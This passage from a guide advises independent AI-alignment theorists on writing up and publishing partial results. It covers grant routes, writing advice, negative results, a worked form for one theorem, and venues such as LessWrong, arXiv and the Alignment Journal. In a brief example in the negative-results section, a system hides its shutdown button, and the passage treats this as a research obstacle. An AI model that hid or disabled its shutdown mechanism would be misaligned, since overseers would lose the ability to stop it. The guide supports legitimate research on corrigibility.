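Writing also exposes gaps in your understanding. Altair, Dovetail's founder, calls explaining an idea to others "a superpowered way to find gaps". He adds that if you no longer feel confused about a concept but can never convince other people that you understand it, you may still be wrong about it. Ruth noticed that her claim about the doors needed another condition only after she had written a draft for a model to find flaws in.

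Funders also need something to read. Some early grants left so little public record that outsiders couldn't tell whether they had succeeded, and the next funder will have the same problem with a theorist who keeps their notes private.

### Habryka's three routes to a grant

Wentworth summarized Habryka's three routes to a Long-Term Future Fund grant as a convincing application, a trusted reference and public writing. Wentworth expected public writing to be the main route for newcomers, who seldom know anyone who can vouch for them. Public writing also makes the other two routes easier. Posts and comments eventually lead to acquaintances, though slowly for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Authors also learn from readers' replies which explanations work, and can then write the application with little effort. Habryka wished applicants would "just pretend they're writing me an email"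 about their plans, but many wrote as if to an academic committee.

This is a second-hand account of a fund that has closed. But Habryka now runs Lightcone Commons. Its application form is short, and an evaluator who has never met the applicant has little other information, so a link to a clear post probably helps there too.

### Wentworth's advice on writing

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth asks researchers to explain the process that actually led them to an idea. In a field without shared methods, that explanation will include intuitions. Wentworth advises tracing them to their sources without formalizing everything or researching every claim in depth. Ruth could say that planning coastguard searches made her suspect that speed mattered. Readers can then judge whether a robot at a door is similar enough to a coastguard search.

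He wants examples of the key problems, the conjectures and the tools, as well as an opening example. Ruth could open with her programming agent and an overseer who tries to work out from its choices how often its changes succeed. Opening with the definition of a discounted decision process with hidden states would lose most of her readers, so she can give it later, once they know what it is for.

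Wentworth also suggests that theorists sketch an empirical test. Ruth might propose telling a programming agent that rewards shrink with time, then offering it two kinds of task with the same success rate, one with tests that take a minute and one with tests that take an hour. If the agent showed no preference for the tasks with quicker tests, her theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't describe that agent. Ruth doesn't have to run the experiment. By describing it, she shows an experimentalist what to try and has to say which real systems she has in mind.

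Finally, Wentworth asks authors to describe what success would look like and how people would use the results. All this makes for a long post, and he considers writing it a central part of the job.

### Negative results

Hobbhahn advises researchers to publish even a negative answer, mostly because of the benefit to the author. Negative results can also save readers time. Suppose a theorist spends two months on an approach that fails, and would need a week to explain why. Two months is almost nine weeks, so the week is worth taking if there is better than about a one-in-nine chance that the post will save someone else from making the same attempt. The chance is easily that high for an approach that most newcomers would think of, but it may not be for an eccentric one.

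But the post has to explain the failure. "I looked for a scoring rule that makes a system safe to switch off and didn't find one" doesn't help much, because the author may have given up too early. A more useful post would say that every rule that stopped the system from hiding its shutdown button also left it with no reason to keep the button working. Another researcher can then work on that obstacle directly or look for a way around it.

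Editors at the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, say they would like more negative results, including impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees and "formalization attempts that failed for an articulable reason".

### Altair's cautious agenda

Some theorists hesitate to publish because they don't want to claim too much. Altair had worked independently for about a year when he wrote *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He worried that the word "agenda" would suggest he meant to pursue the problems in it for a long time, that he expected results, or even that he belonged to a larger organization. He posted it anyway, to clarify his plans for himself, to let other people see what he was doing, and to invite criticism.

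He dealt with the worry by saying how far he had got. He compared his stage to the start of a doctorate and his mathematics to a student's halfway through the first semester of graduate school. He warned that his plans would keep changing and that he would drop anything he no longer thought valuable. He also listed what he was not doing, such as experiments. He felt that any timeline for the research would be a lie, but he used a doctorate as a rough guide. By the end of his third year he should have enough to write up as a paper, and after six years he hoped for a substantial body of results, even if they were negative.

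In 2025, after three years, he acknowledged that he had no result of his own, so he had probably missed the first of these targets. Readers can tell because he had written the target down. A vaguer agenda would have been safer for him but less useful to anyone deciding whether to fund or join him.

Modest wording doesn't satisfy everyone. When Altair explained agent foundations in a later post, one reader was glad he had tried but found the explanation deeply unsatisfying, like virtually every other LessWrong post on the subject. This reader wanted to know whether the theory explained anything about people or today's AI models, and in which respects they behave like agents. If it explained nothing about either, the reader asked, why trust it about future systems? Another reader compared the field to string theory and asked for testable predictions about current or near-future systems.

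Altair replied that by "experiments" he had meant things like training a neural network, not all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he will look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. Someone else defended him by listing ideas that began as abstract thought, such as Turing machines and information theory. But that list includes only successes, and the critic had already pointed out that people forget the elegant mathematics that never found a use.

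A theorist who doesn't have a theory yet can still partly answer the critics by listing the cases a definition has to handle. Altair's agenda includes such a list for optimization, which he describes as steering a system into a small set of its possible states. His list includes evolution and a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle. A good definition should make clear whether the cap is optimizing anything. Adding a current AI model to the list and saying what the definition implies about it would answer much of the critics' complaint. If the definition doesn't imply anything about the model yet, the author can say so.

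### A form for a partial result

Ruth's write-up needs to separate what she proved from what she hoped to prove. A short form at the top of the post can do this.

| Part | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|
| Original question | Can two different environments lead a hurried robot with poor sight to make the same choices in every bet? |
| Result and assumptions | Yes, at two doors, for bets covering the same number of tries. One door opens on 75% of tries, and each opening costs the robot ten extra steps. The other opens on about 64% and costs no extra steps. Each step of delay multiplies a bet's value by 0.95, and bets pay only when the robot is ready for another try. |
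| What failed, and why | Bets covering different numbers of tries tell these doors apart, because each failure multiplies a bet's value by 0.25 at one door and 0.36 at the other. A bet paid at the moment of the try also tells them apart. A search for two environments that no bet can distinguish found neither a pair nor a proof that none exists. |
| Confidence | The theorem: almost certain, since Lean accepted the proof and the statement is the intended one. That some pair defeats every bet when the overseer can't time the robot's tries: about 50%. That delays like this mislead overseers in practice: about 20%, based on one specialist's reply. |
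| What to try next | Here only openings cost time. Try doors where failures cost time as well. |

The separate confidence figures keep readers from assuming that Lean verified the whole post. The restriction to bets with the same number of tries should also appear in Ruth's first paragraph, because anyone who misses it will think she proved something false. The Alignment Journal requires authors to make caveats as prominent as their seriousness deserves, and to put them in the abstract if necessary.

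A successor might find the last row the most useful. Suppose a reader takes up Ruth's suggestion and imagines two new doors. The first opens with probability 1/(1 + 0.95⁵), or about 56.4%, and each opening delays the robot by five steps. The second opens with probability of about 43.6%, and jams for five steps whenever it fails to open. A five-step delay multiplies a bet's value by 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. At the first door, an opening therefore multiplies the value by 0.5638 × 0.7738, or about 0.436, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.5638, which is also about 0.436. At the second door the two calculations swap, so both outcomes again multiply the value by about 0.436.

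Every bet is now worth the same at both doors, even if the bets cover different numbers of tries. The reader has removed the restriction in Ruth's theorem, perhaps in an afternoon, because she said where to look. Her original question remains open, because a bet paid at the moment of the try would still be worth more at one door than at the other.

### Where to publish without an affiliation

LessWrong is the easiest place to start because anyone can submit a post, though moderators check a newcomer's first one. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, but only approved members can post directly to the Alignment Forum.

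LessWrong tightened its rules on AI-written text in March 2026. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, authors must put anything that a language model wrote or substantially revised into a marked block that names the model, even if they then edit the text by hand. A model may lightly edit an author's own text, and may help find facts and arguments, provided the author writes the sentences. Code is exempt, so Ruth could publish a Lean proof that a model wrote without marking it. Software rejects posts with too much unmarked AI text, even from established users, and moderators will probably reject a newcomer's post that is mostly marked blocks.

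The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as the author's testimony. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, it is awkward to discover that a model added it. They also warn that a model's edits often change a sentence's meaning in ways the author doesn't notice. This is especially risky with partial results, because removing one qualifier can make them false. Some established authors who dictate their drafts and have a model tidy the transcript objected to labelling the result as AI text. Habryka told them that light tidying needs no label.

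arXiv, a free archive of preprints (papers posted before peer review), puts a paper where mathematicians and computer scientists outside alignment are more likely to see it. But it has become harder for unaffiliated people to use. Until 21 January 2026, a first-time author needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Now they need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. People who have already posted in the same section don't. According to *Math Endorsement*, the mathematics section may endorse someone automatically if they have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, but they also need an institutional address.

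An unaffiliated theorist will therefore usually have to ask someone, most obviously a researcher whose theorem the paper extends. Ruth could send her two pages to Cifuentes or Nayebi. Appealing to arXiv is unlikely to work. *Open Letter* (2026) describes an independent researcher who disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions".

arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Someone with no co-author to catch an invented reference should look up every one. In computer science, arXiv takes review articles and position papers only after peer review, so an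 agenda like Altair's might not qualify.

The Alignment Journal opened to all submissions in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). It grew partly out of Iliad's conferences and suits theory better than most machine learning venues do. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular AI model or dataset disappeared, such as theorems, formal frameworks, or conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". A paper must also be correct, improve understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors reject agenda essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Ruth's theorem fits the subject, but she would have to argue that somebody needs it. Cifuentes's extension of the world-model theorem is among the first papers under review.

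Authors can submit in any format, but they must first post a preprint under their own names on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. A LessWrong post doesn't count. arXiv's endorsement rule can therefore keep an unaffiliated author out of the journal too, unless one of the other archives suits the paper.

The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, so theorists who submit there may get a critic with a reason to read the whole proof, which they otherwise lack. When the journal accepts a paper, it publishes a summary of the review, which could help a funder who can't follow the mathematics judge the paper. Theorists can also nominate themselves as reviewers. Under a possible pay scale the journal gave in April, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The journal is too new for anyone to know how fast it will be or how many papers it will accept.

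Iliad had already tried payments and published reviews in its conference proceedings. The first issue had nine papers, and Iliad planned a second for its August 2025 conference. In the comments on Gietelink Oldenziel's *Proceedings of ILIAD*, one of the organizers wrote that they ask whether at least a few researchers will find a paper significantly more useful than anything already written, not whether it is new enough to deserve publication. This test is helpful for a partial result wherever its author submits it.

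Conferences in neighbouring fields are another option. Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions* for its latest round, which closed on 12 October 2026, set no page limit but warned that reviewers might not read past page 12. Authors submit through the OpenReview website, where moderators can take up to two weeks to approve an account that has no institutional email address, so it is best to register well before a deadline.

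### Publishing early, late or not at all

Theorists who publish early get criticism while they can still use it, and they are less likely to be scooped, as Ruth was on her first theorem. But a reader who gives up on a confusing first version may not open the second. The Alignment Journal refuses work that has appeared in another journal or conference, but it encourages preprints, and the rule doesn't mention forum posts. Ruth can post her theorem as soon as she has checked it and written a clear first page, then submit a fuller version.

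Waiting is easier to defend when the author can't yet explain the idea. One reader asked Altair how he would know he was making progress, and hoped for something faster than a few years. Another replied that too much pressure for speed and clarity would push researchers towards easy problems. Their example was Einstein, who began to puzzle over light at 16, told few people, and had nothing to publish on it for about ten years. The first reader accepted the risk but thought the field had to try anyway. Einstein is also an example chosen with hindsight because he succeeded, and for the last few of those years he had a salary from the Swiss patent office. Someone on a six-month grant could keep dated private notes on the vague idea and publish something smaller in the meantime.

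Theorists also withhold results that they think could be dangerous. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because they might help others build more capable AI. This concern is most serious for results that show how to build something, and it hardly applies to an impossibility theorem or to Ruth's warning about when to pay out bets. Secrecy also does more harm to people who work alone, because they have no colleagues who know the result and can check it. Before deciding, they could show it to one or two researchers they trust, who may find that it is wrong or already known. If it does seem dangerous, the author may still be able to publish the question and the failed approaches.
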